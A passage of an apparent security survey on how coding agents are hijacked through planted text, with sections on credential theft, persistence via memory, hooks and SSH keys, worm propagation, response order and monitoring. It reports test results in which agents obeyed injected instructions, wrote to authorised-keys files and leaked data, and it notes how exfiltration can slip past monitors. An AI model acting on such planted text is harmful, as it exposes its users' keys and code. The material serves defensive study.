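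Cline now relies on temporary authorisation to publish, and the Codex project used a similar arrangement. An attacker who controlled the right workflow could have obtained that authorisation without stealing a stored npm token.

### What the record leaves out

A working demonstration shows that a route exists, but not how often attackers use it. Scans of public workflows come closer to measuring exposure. Fendley and colleagues' program could hijack 4,174 of the 112,568 workflows it scanned, or 3.7%. Wang and colleagues also report 3.7%, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure is a share of workflows that use AI tools, while Fendley and colleagues selected active repositories whether or not they used an agent.

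Neither scan counted thefts. Fendley and colleagues ran the workflows in private copies, with invented secrets and permissions they controlled. The damage an attacker could do in the original repositories depends on the keys and permissions there. There are many potential targets, since Wang and colleagues found Anthropic's action alone in 5,212 workflows.

Researchers' choice of targets also affects which flaws get reported. Aikido, Noma, Depi and Tenet all sell products that address the flaws they report, and a company has little reason to publish an attack that failed. Researchers also return to the same products. PromptPwnd, Comment and Control, and GitInject all cover the Gemini action, so three reports of stolen keys don't mean three vulnerable products. The action is an attractive target because its code is public and Google pays for reports. A product that appears in no reports may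 be safer, or researchers may have looked at it less.

Companies influence whether flaws in their products become public and how others classify them. Worty and Madder thank OpenAI for letting them tell their story, which suggests that other researchers may not get permission. GitHub treated the Copilot attack as a design limitation. The chain of flaws in the Codex case has no CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability, so a count based on vulnerability databases would leave it out.

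Thefts are even easier to miss. The theft from Cline came to light because the thief published something. On 11 February, Cline believed that it had revoked every exposed token and that its releases were clean. If the thief had never used the token, or had used a different key to copy private code, that might have remained the official account. Once the theft was known, outsiders could investigate it because Cline's repository was public and an archive had kept the deleted issue. When a key is stolen from a private repository, outsiders have no such records. The company may never learn that an agent was involved, and it has little incentive to publish what it knows.

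Selective reporting of successful attacks makes hijacking look easier than it is, while undetected and unreported thefts make it look rarer than it is. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

It would help to count real attempts, as researchers have done for a related attack. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises the security company Radware's findings on at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Their hidden commands targeted workflows that paste such text into shell scripts and did not target AI agents. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but couldn't tell whether they had changed any code. A similar search of public issues for instructions aimed at agents would give a minimum number of attempts, including some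 since deleted, but it would miss any planted in private systems such as error trackers.

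## How an attacker keeps access after the agent stops

Closing a hijacked session stops the agent but doesn't undo what it did. An attacker can keep access by using a copied key that nobody has revoked, or by adding a key or account of their own. They can also change a file or setting so that it hijacks the agent again, or alter code that other people and machines run. One attack can do all of these, and each needs a separate fix.

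| How access lasts | What ends it | What doesn't end it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied key | Revoking the key, or its expiry | Deleting the forged report, closing the session or wiping the machine | Real thefts |
| An added key, account or build machine | Removing it everywhere the attacker added it | Replacing the developer's own keys | Real attacks by malware; tests with hijacked agents |
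| A changed instruction, memory, plugin or setting | Restoring a trusted copy and deleting every other copy of the planted text | Starting a new session, or uninstalling the package that made the change | Real attacks by malware; tests with planted text |
| Altered code or workflows | Removing the change from every branch and published version | Revoking the key that the attacker used to make it | Real attacks by malware; tests with hijacked agents |

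In most real cases, ordinary malware itself made the changes that let an attacker keep access. Almost all the evidence that planted text can get an agent to make them comes from tests.

### A copied key

Deleting the forged report removes the instructions that hijacked the agent, but the attacker's copy of a bearer key still works. Even if the developer reinstalls the operating system, the key works until it expires or the service revokes it.

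One unrevoked key can lead to several further compromises. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked key for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models. They then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stole more credentials and installed a backdoor.

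That case shows what an attacker can do with an unrevoked key, though not how agents lose keys. A copied key works the same way whether it came from a hijacked agent, a phishing email or a leak, so the evidence from conventional theft applies in full to this way of keeping access, but not to the other three.

### A key or account that the attacker adds

Liu and colleagues tested whether code editors would write to the authorised-keys file. They planted an instruction in a rules file to read the authorised-keys file and write the same contents back, supposedly to check that the editor had permission. They ran the task once in each of five set-ups.

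| Editor and model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic model selection | Overwrote the file directly |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | Made a temporary copy, then overwrote the file |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Made a temporary copy, then overwrote the file |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | Made a temporary copy, then overwrote the file |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ignored the task and only installed packages |

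Four of the five complied, but none of them added an attacker's key. The test shows that planted text could get the editors to write to the file. A model might still refuse to add an unfamiliar key, or it might add one if given a convincing reason. As in the study's other tests, the editors ran commands without asking.

A single run gives little evidence about any one set-up. By the 95% Wilson interval, one success in one run is consistent with a true success rate from 21% to 100%, and one failure with a rate from 0% to 79%. Copilot with Gemini may therefore be no safer than the others.

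Other tasks in the study came closer to giving an attacker new access. Across the same five set-ups, tasks that involved creating user accounts succeeded in 12 of 15 tests, and tasks that used cron succeeded in 12 of 20. Cron is a standard scheduler that can restart a program at set times. Across all persistence techniques, Cursor with automatic model selection complied in 116 of 185 tests (62.7%).

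The security company StepSecurity found that the Sha1-Hulud worm, which spreads itself through software packages, gave attackers added access by installing malicious self-hosted runners. A self-hosted runner is a computer that runs build jobs for GitHub but is supplied by its owner. Anyone who can send it jobs can run commands on it. A runner has its own registration, so replacing the developer's token doesn't remove it.

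An SSH key added by the attacker still works after the developer replaces their own, so someone has to delete it from every server the agent could reach. Even then, any SSH connection the attacker already has open continues until someone closes it.

### Poisoned memory and rules files

Some harnesses save notes between sessions so that the agent remembers a project or its user's preferences. If planted text gets into those notes, it can hijack later sessions that never read the original source. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a website that stores a malicious comment and serves it to every later visitor.

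Two studies of Claude Code reached different conclusions about how easily outside text gets into memory. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid a request to remember a rule in the middle of ordinary quiz material, worded as if the user were speaking. The agent saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts. In new sessions, it followed the rule and leaked private information in 81.7% of attempts, for example by adding the attacker's account to a calendar invitation.

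The second figure must come only from sessions in which the memory was already poisoned, because with one model 92.5% of the later sessions leaked information although only 69.7% of attempts had saved the rule. Multiplying the two averages gives a chance of about 55% that a document both poisons the memory and causes a later leak.

Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, found that outside text rarely led agents to overwrite their own trusted files. They tested Claude Code with two Anthropic models and Codex with two OpenAI models, while Huang and colleagues ran Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models probably explain much of the difference, though the studies also targeted different files. The high rates Huang and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about Claude Code as most people use it.

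The success rate also varied with the document's format. Claude Code saved the rule to memory in 91.4% of attempts with plain text, 61.9% with PDFs and 47.5% with images. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents handle PDFs and images more cautiously because they read them through a tool. Forged error reports also reach an agent through a tool, so the lower rates may better indicate how often that attack would succeed.

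Text already in a trusted file is more dangerous. Gadgil and colleagues planted such text themselves and found that it could affect both the current session and later ones. The success rate varied a lot by model and by the attacker's aim. One planted rule, presented as licence auditing, required the agent to add code to every new Python file that would print the developer's private SSH key. An agent that followed the rule would keep writing programs that expose the key, even after the developer replaced it.

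An attacker can use malware to write to these files without having to persuade a model to do it. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory and settings for all projects, and the changes survived a reboot. Anthropic has since blocked that method. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious skills from a public marketplace poisoned agents' memory files.

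How a harness loads memory affects how often poisoned memory comes back. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes adds saved memory to the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it. Poisoned memory came back more often in Hermes for every type of attack tested. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files also load automatically.

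Deleting the poisoned entry may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the text elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that found four ways text enters an agent's memory. The agent may save it on request, save it because the system prompt requires it to keep certain information, include it in a summary of a long conversation, or turn a past task into a saved procedure.

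The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes sessions in which the original memory entry reintroduced the poison from those in which another entry did. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether a poisoned memory can be repaired without losing the useful notes. Until such repairs are reliable, restoring the whole memory to its state before the attack, or clearing it, is safer. Adding a warning to the prompt is a poor substitute, since the warning that Huang and colleagues tested had little effect once the rule was in memory.

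### Settings and plugins that run code

An attacker can regain access through a settings file. Many harnesses let these files define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A team can store hooks in its code repository so that everyone's agent behaves the same way. An attacker who adds a hook there can run a program on the computer of each person who opens the project. The attack doesn't depend on persuading the model, so a model that resists injection doesn't prevent it.

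Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analysed the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm and found that it used stolen GitHub tokens to add malicious settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. The settings launched the malware when someone started a session or opened the folder. As Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, uninstalling the package that brought in the malware doesn't remove these settings, because they are separate files.

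A related worm called Hades used both hooks and planted text. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports that it looked for the configuration files of fourteen AI agents and systems. In Claude Code and VS Code, its files ran the malware directly. In Cursor, Copilot and two other tools, they contained instructions for the model to run it. Hades is a real attack that used rules files to hijack agents, but Fogel, whose company sells protection for coding agents, analysed the code without running it, so the analysis can't show how often the agents followed the instructions.

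Plugins can also change after a developer has approved them. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each tool could tie a plugin to one reviewed version of its code, but none checked that the downloaded files matched that version. Because Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one. Trent reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw, Microsoft had no fix for Copilot at the time of disclosure, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. AIR Security demonstrated the attack with its own test exploits.

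### Altered code and attacks that spread

An attacker who can change a project's code or build workflows can reach everyone who uses them. Revoking the token used to make the change prevents further changes but leaves the malicious code in place. Anyone who has already run the code may also have had their own keys stolen.

Agents will put such code into a project. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues told Cursor to write the attacker's commands into a program file instead of running them in the terminal. The file contained signs of the malicious task in 277 of 314 tests, or 88.2%. The researchers were testing whether blocking the terminal would stop the attacks, but the result also matters for persistence because the commands would run again whenever a developer ran the program.

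A poisoned repository can then hijack the next developer's agent. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that hides malicious material in repositories and improves the disguise each time an agent detects it. Its attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time overall and more than 90% when the aim was to insert a backdoor. The researchers also tested 12 models in four harnesses on 384 poisoned repositories and found that even commercial agents failed to defend against them.

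More than 500 GitHub accounts began adding key-stealing workflows to tens of thousands of repositories on 7 October 2026, according to Socket's findings in The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). Hades also planted such workflows, often disguising them as security scans and deleting the record of the run after stealing the secrets.

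Hades could keep spreading after a registry had removed the package that started the infection:

1. A developer installs a malicious package or opens an infected repository, and the malware steals a GitHub token.
2. The malware finds every repository that the token can change and adds malicious agent settings to it.
3. A colleague opens one of those repositories in an AI tool, which runs the malware.
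4. The malware steals the colleague's token and repeats the process.

Fogel reports that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories. In another case, it added the same change to five repositories within 49 seconds. A team that removes malicious settings one repository at a time can't keep up while the stolen token still works.

One known outbreak involved a coding agent. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. An attacker took over an active coding assistant session at an unnamed software company, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After someone accepted the recommendation, the attacker stole GitHub tokens and spread the Shai-Hulud worm through about 100 internal repositories. The attacker also poisoned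 one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee. Mandiant's public account doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session, so the case isn't clear evidence of prompt injection.

These worms are programs that copy themselves using stolen tokens. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a worm in the laboratory that the agents themselves copied. Planted text led an agent to add instructions to the startup section of its AGENTS.md file. When the agent restarted, it followed the instructions and passed them on to other agents, for example through a shared chat channel. This attack needs no stolen key, but each new agent has to follow the instructions. Hades and Shai-Hulud don't need the agent's cooperation wherever they can use hooks.

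### A theft found after three days

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a rented server. At 10:00 on Monday, the agent reads a forged error report and runs the attacker's program. The program copies a cloud token that lasts one hour, a publishing key created that morning and valid for 90 days, and a cloud key that never expires. It also adds the attacker's public SSH key to the server's authorised-keys file. The team discovers the theft at 10:00 on Thursday.

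| Time | Event | One-hour token | 90-day key | Key with no expiry | Added SSH key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The attacker's program runs | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Monday 11:00 | The short token runs out | Expired | Works | Works | Works |
| Thursday 10:00 | The team discovers the theft | Expired | Works | Works | Works |
| Thursday 10:10 | The team deletes the forged report and closes the session | Expired | Works | Works | Works |
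| Thursday 10:20 | The team cuts the server off from the network | Expired | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Thursday 11:00 | The team finishes copying the logs and disk | Expired | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Thursday 11:30 | The team revokes both copied keys from a clean laptop | Expired | Revoked | Revoked | Blocked |
| Thursday 12:00 | The team deletes the added SSH key and restores the agent's settings | Expired | Revoked | Revoked | Removed |

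Deleting the report and closing the session does not affect any item in the table. Isolating the server blocks access with the SSH key, which only opens that server, but the attacker can still use the copied keys from anywhere. Without a response, the 90-day key would have worked for another 87 days, and the key with no expiry would have worked indefinitely.

If the team had put the server back online at 11:30, the added SSH key would have worked again, and the attacker could have logged in and stolen the new keys too. The expired token also needs investigation, because the attacker had an hour to use it and may have created a longer-lasting key.

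### The order of response

The timeline suggests isolating the machine first, then keeping the logs, revoking and reissuing keys from a clean machine, and finally checking for added keys and changed agent settings. Some recent malware makes it dangerous to revoke keys first, which many teams would do to limit how long the attacker can use them.

In August 2026, a worm spread through keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of npm packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that the worm installed a program that tested the stolen GitHub token every minute. If GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command supplied by the attacker. Marinho couldn't say what the command would do, because the attacker could change it remotely. In the Shai-Hulud source code that Datadog Security Labs analysed, the default command deleted the user's home folder.

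Isolating the machine first prevents this, because the program never receives GitHub's rejection. Isolation also stops further theft from that machine. The machine should stay switched on, because shutting it down would destroy any evidence in its memory.

Marinho recommends removing the malware before revoking any keys, and Fogel gives similar advice for Hades. However, the attacker's copies of the keys keep working during the clean-up. If every infected machine is offline, a team could instead revoke the keys immediately from a clean computer, as long as it removes the malware before reconnecting anything. That is riskier if the team has missed an infected machine, such as a server that Hades could have copied itself to over SSH.

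A central search reduces this risk. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the company scanned all its employees' computers at once for traces of the malware instead of asking each engineer to check. The company planned to isolate any infected machine, copy its disk and only then replace the keys. The advice to follow this order is based on how the malware works and on responders' experience, not on tests comparing it with other orders.

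Marinho recommends revoking npm tokens first, because the worm used them to infect more packages, followed by GitHub tokens, cloud keys and any other secret that was in a file on the machine. Before revoking each key, the team should record its identifier so that they can search the service's logs for what the attacker did with it.

Besides the infected machine, the last check has to include the authorised-keys files on other servers, new accounts and tokens, self-hosted runners, and the agent's rules, memory, plugins and hooks. Marinho advises rebuilding build servers and any other machine where the malware definitely ran, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.

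### How responses fail

A team can revoke the wrong token, as Cline did, and believe it has ended the theft. It can check simply by trying the old key afterwards from a clean machine. A team can also issue a new key without cancelling the old one, which leaves both working.

Investigators who download a malicious repository to study it and open it in an AI tool may trigger the hook they are looking for and infect their own machines. It is safer to inspect the settings files first, in a program that doesn't run project hooks. A list of people who installed the malicious package also misses anyone who was infected just by opening the repository.

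Teams may also clean only the main branch of the repository. The Shai-Hulud code added its files to nearly every branch, so a developer who switches to an old one can bring the malware back. Searching for changes by unfamiliar authors won't reliably find the files, because Hades disguised some of its changes as the work of Claude or of GitHub's own automation, and in Microsoft's case it used a real contributor's stolen token.

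A scan can find nothing on a machine that was previously infected. In the keyv attack, the program that watched the stolen token deleted itself after 24 hours, so a team that discovered the theft after three days might find no trace of the program. The team would still have to treat every key on that machine as stolen.

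## How agent hijacking compares with conventional credential theft

Attackers stole developers' keys long before coding agents existed. They phished for passwords, infected computers with malware that collects saved logins, published malicious software packages and searched public code for keys left there by mistake. Several organisations count such incidents every year, but most of the evidence on agent hijacking comes from tests, so it is easier to compare how the attacks work than how often they happen.

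### What the incident statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines anonymised cases from almost 100 contributors, including incident-response companies, law-enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries and counts a case as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Verizon dates the cases from October 2024 to November 2025, while Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025.

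The table shows how attackers first got in. Verizon's figures leave out breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse, and Mandiant's leave out cases where investigators couldn't identify the way in.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing, mainly by email | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Deception in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
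| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |

Software flaws rank first in both overall columns but matter much less in the cloud cases, where attackers more often deceived someone or logged in with stolen credentials. The cloud cases are more comparable to thefts of developers' keys.

The share of attacks that began with stolen credentials fell in both datasets, from 22% to 13% in Verizon's and from 16% to 9% in Mandiant's. Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon's figure fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) separately. These figures cover only the first step of an attack. According to GitGuardian, Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw often needs a key to go further, and a hijacked agent could supply one at that stage too.

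Neither dataset reports a separate share for password-stealing malware. Mandiant puts logins taken by such malware in the same category as keys found in exposed code and credentials bought from other criminals. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, quotes Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had a password-stealing malware infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, and that half of those had one within 95 days of it. This timing doesn't show that the infections or leaks led to the attacks. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days, so many of them would have had a leak within 95 days of any date.

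GitGuardian's secrets report counts exposed keys, whether or not anyone stole them. The company scanned public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) and found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew faster, by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%.

Many exposed keys no longer work. GitGuardian also found 80,000 credentials on GitLab servers and Docker registries exposed to the internet, but only 10,000 were valid. A similar share of the secrets stolen by malicious packages in the Shai-Hulud 2 outbreak were valid. At least 3,760 of the 33,185 unique secrets still worked when GitGuardian analysed the stolen data, including 581 GitHub personal access tokens.

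An attacker who searches public code also misses the places where most keys are. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the leaks inside companies, 28% happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. A hijacked agent may be able to read all of these, because developers connect agents to private repositories and company tickets to make them useful.

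### Keys that agents leak without an attack

Some keys leak through coding agents that nobody has hijacked. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can tell it not to ask again. According to Lakera, Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The developer may publish that file with the rest of the project.

The security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets, including database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials, that had leaked this way in 1,994 repositories (Smith, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, 2026). An earlier scan of about 46,500 published packages found that 428 contained the settings file and 30 exposed live credentials (TechTalks, *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries*, 2026). Secret scanners often miss such keys because the keys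 are in saved commands and not in the code.

The keys Apiiro counted should be classed as leaked secrets, since an attacker can collect them by searching, without steering an agent. Apiiro found fewer than one for every 10,000 secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025. The leak matters more to the individual developer, who clicked a button to save time and had no reason to think it would store a password.

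GitGuardian also reports that commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, against 1.5% for public commits overall. This isn't evidence of hijacking either. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines, so the rate per line was probably similar, and by December the rate per commit had fallen to the level of human-only commits. The 3.2% figure also looks slightly too high, because GitGuardian reports a peak monthly rate of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and the annual average can't be higher than the peak month.

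### Gheist and Testmetest

Two campaigns reported in October 2026 show how much an attacker can do with stolen developer credentials and no agent. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, describe one that they and their colleagues at the security company Wiz had tracked since 15 September. An automated program took stolen GitHub tokens and did the following with each:

1. It created a new branch, or parallel version of the code, in every repository that the token could change.
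2. It added a workflow that wrote the repository's secrets into the log of its own run. The program encoded the secrets so that GitHub, which masks them only when they appear word for word, didn't hide them.
3. It downloaded the log through GitHub's API and deleted the run seconds later.

McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from more than 850 accounts, or about 16 per account. Each branch was an attempt, and many failed. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) reports that on 28 July GitHub had begun holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories for approval, which stopped the program there. Zorz's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) points out that the hold doesn't cover private repositories, and the program succeeded in some of those.

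Inside some companies, the program switched between the tokens of several employees and automation accounts within minutes. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same company to list the contents of AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores keys, so one stolen token could lead to many others.

*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) pairs Gheist with a separate campaign called Testmetest, which also relied on stolen developer credentials. Smith writes that the two campaigns exposed weaknesses in GitHub's workflows, in repository scanning and in the configuration of AI coding assistants. An attacker can exploit an assistant's configuration, as the Hades worm did, without getting a model to do anything.

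None of these steps depended on how the attackers obtained the tokens. In November, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories.

### The routes side by side

The table compares agent hijacking with four conventional routes. The entries on scale use different units, so they can't be ranked against each other.

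| | Phishing | Password-stealing malware | Malicious package | Search for leaked keys | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker needs first** | A way to reach the victim and a believable story | A way to get malware onto the computer | A package that people will install | Access to public code | A place to write text that an agent will read |
| **What the victim must do** | Enter a password, approve access or run a command | Usually open or install something | Install or update the package | Publish a key by mistake | Ask an agent for help, or run one that starts automatically |
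| **Keys reached** | Passwords, and whatever access the victim can approve | Saved passwords, browser logins and key files | Any that the person installing it can read | Those in public code | Any that the agent can read or use |
| **Whether multi-factor login helps** | Often | With passwords, but not with copied login sessions | Rarely | With passwords, but not with most other keys | Rarely |
| **Reliability** | Depends on the person and the story | High if nothing blocks it | High if nothing blocks it | Low for each key found, since many have stopped working | 0–100% in tests, depending on the model and wording |
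| **Scale on record** | First step in 16% of Verizon's breaches | No separate count | 6,943 machines in one outbreak | 28.65 million newly exposed secrets in 2025 | One probable theft (Cline), and more than 100 agents in Tenet's test |
| **Traces** | Messages, calls and unfamiliar logins | The malware and its network traffic | The package, its file reads and its network traffic | Few until someone uses the key | The planted text, the agent's log and the effects of its commands |
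| **How long access lasts** | Until the victim changes the password and ends open sessions | Until every copied login stops working | Until every copied key stops working, or longer with a backdoor | Often years | As long as the copied keys work, or only for the session if the agent never copies them |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A bearer key works without that login, so anyone who steals the key doesn't need the second proof. Multi-factor login helps most against phishing, but attackers have bypassed it there too. Mandiant describes one group that phoned help desks, impersonated employees and asked for changes to the employees' multi-factor settings. Another group persuaded employees to authorise a modified version of a business application, which could then read the company's data.

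One clear advantage of hijacking for an attacker is that it doesn't require the developer to make a mistake, such as believing a strange email or misspelling a package's name.

The drawback of hijacking an agent is that the attacker has less control. A malicious package runs the same way on every machine that installs it, whereas planted text can fail because the company uses a different model, the vendor recently updated the model, or the agent isn't connected to the service that holds the text. An attacker who wants as many keys as possible would therefore probably still choose a malicious package. Hijacking makes more sense against a particular organisation whose agent is known to read public reports or issues.

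Tenet's forged error report closely resembles ClickFix, a conventional phishing technique in which a web page tells a visitor to run a command, supposedly to repair a fault or prove that they are human. The difference is that in Tenet's case an agent read the advice and ran the command. Mandiant reports that Google's analysts identified dozens of groups using ClickFix in 2025.

### Where the routes merge

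Once an agent installs a malicious package by following instructions in a forged report, the theft proceeds as if a developer had installed the package by hand. The program has the same permissions, finds the same files and leaves the same traces on the machine. Hijacking replaces only the first step, in which a person would have had to choose the package.

The order can also be reversed, with malware running first and then using an AI tool. Mandiant investigated a compromised npm package that installed a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT. The stealer checked whether the computer had any command-line AI tools and, if so, gave them a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. It then looked for GitHub and npm tokens and copied any it found to a public GitHub repository. This wasn't indirect prompt injection, because the attacker already had code running on the machine and the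 AI tool only saved them from having to write a better search program.

Attackers combine conventional routes in the same way. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that added phishing and a credential stealer triggered by the VS Code editor to repositories it had already compromised. Sophos describes another incident in which a poisoned VS Code extension stole access tokens from a GitHub employee's computer, and the attacker used them to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

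The person who steals a key may not be the one who uses it. Mandiant found that the group that breaks in often hands its access to a second group, sometimes in less than 30 seconds. If the second group deploys ransomware, the victim focuses on that, and the original theft may be many steps earlier in the records.

Because of these overlaps, a company that limits which packages can run, or what a newly installed package can reach, gets some protection from hijacked agents without having to detect the planted text. These limits help much less if the agent can do the damage using only its ordinary tools.

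### What the account may do and what the task needs

Tenet calls its attack an "Authorised Intent Chain" and argues that security tools don't flag it because the rules permit every step, from submitting the report to running the package.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the problem more precisely. The paper concerns shared supercomputers, where researchers use agents to diagnose failed computing jobs. Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A. Someone has planted instructions in the job's log, and the agent follows them and reads project B's data. The system's permission checks allow this because the researcher's account may read both projects, even though the task concerned only project A.

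The account's authority is everything the user may do, while the task's authority is the part of it that the current job calls for. A hijacked agent stays inside the first and leaves the second. Li goes through the controls that supercomputing centres already use and finds that none of them records the task:

| Control | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether the user or the planted text prompted the action |
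| File permissions | What the account may open | Whether the current task needs it |
| Usage accounting and quotas | How much computing time the account used | Whether the user asked for that use |
| Separation between users | That one user can't reach another's processes | An agent that turns against the user it works for |
| Monitoring of data transfers | What leaves through the channels it covers | Data sent through an approved channel, such as a request to a model provider |
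| A log of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Why it did it |

The distinction applies to coding agents. A developer's account may have permission to read the cloud keys in the home folder, but repairing a button on a web page doesn't require them. Li's paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it explains why permission checks fail without showing how often. Users would also have to say what a task covers, and the paper leaves open how they could do this in advance for exploratory work. Debugging is often hard to delimit because the cause of a web page's fault may turn out to be an expired database password.

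Tenet is right that a tool which checks only permissions would let the attack through. But many security tools also check for unusual behaviour, even when the account is allowed to do it, so they may still detect the attack. For example, Gheist's tokens were valid and could create branches and add workflows, but GitHub held the runs in public repositories because they looked malicious.

Tenet's field test also can't show how often security tools would detect such an attack, because Tenet knew only of cases where no firewall blocked its package's message. Even in those cases, a tool may have raised an alert that nobody at Tenet saw. And since the package apparently didn't open any key files, a monitor for programs that read such files would have had little to detect.

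### Traces that a monitor could catch

A theft that follows Tenet's pattern leaves evidence in up to four places.

The machine, and often the company's network, can record which packages an agent installs. A package that nobody at the company has used before is worth checking, particularly if its author published it that week. But this evidence is weak on its own, because debugging often requires new packages.

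An operating system can record which program opens which file. Few packages have a good reason to open a private SSH key during installation, but cloud tools read cloud keys every time they run. Reading a key from an environment variable leaves no such record, because each program receives a copy when it starts. File reads by an agent's own file-reading tool are also harder to judge than those by an unknown program, because reading files is most of what the tool does.

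Stolen keys have to leave the machine, and a connection to an unknown server soon after an installation is suspicious. Attackers can avoid suspicion by sending the keys through a service the developer already uses. QUIETVAULT sent tokens to GitHub, and IntelFusions notes that Gheist gave defenders no outside address to block. Li points out that a request to an approved model provider can also carry private data.

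Later use of a stolen key can leave evidence, because cloud providers and code hosts can log where each request came from and what it did. A token suddenly used from another country, or a single program using several employees' tokens within minutes, is hard to explain innocently. Gheist's requests were labeled "gheist", and its branch names all began the same way. The service holds this evidence, so an attacker who controls the developer's machine can't erase it. The evidence appears however the thief got the key, but only after the theft.

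The signs are more useful in combination. Suppose a company's agents install 500 packages a day, and 1% of harmless installations contact an address that the company hasn't seen before. A monitor that flags all of these would raise five false alarms a day, and people would soon ignore it. If 1% of harmless installations also read a key file, and the two events are unrelated, one in 10,000 will do both. A monitor that flags only those would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because the events are related. A legitimate cloud tool, for example, reads a key and then contacts the cloud.

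A monitor with information about the task could do better still. Li recommends that agent software record where each piece of text came from and distinguish the resources the task needs from those the account can reach. An investigator could then see that an installation command came from an error report and not from the developer. Li is building a benchmark, TaskBound, to test whether such defences work without making the agent useless.

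Companies often don't discover intrusions themselves. In Mandiant's investigations in the Americas, half of the victims first heard of the attack from someone else, and 17% heard from the attackers, through a ransom note or an extortion attempt. Across all regions, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days. A thief who quietly uses a copied key and asks for no money gives the victim fewer chances to find out.

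### Misusing a key without copying it

All four conventional routes give the attacker something to take away, such as a password or a copied key. A hijacked agent can do harm with a key that never leaves the developer's machine. If the agent is logged in to a code host, it can change a repository. In Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstration, an agent changed a company's DNS records using access the company had given it. Li notes that a hijacked agent on a supercomputer could use up a research project's computing time by submitting unnecessary jobs.

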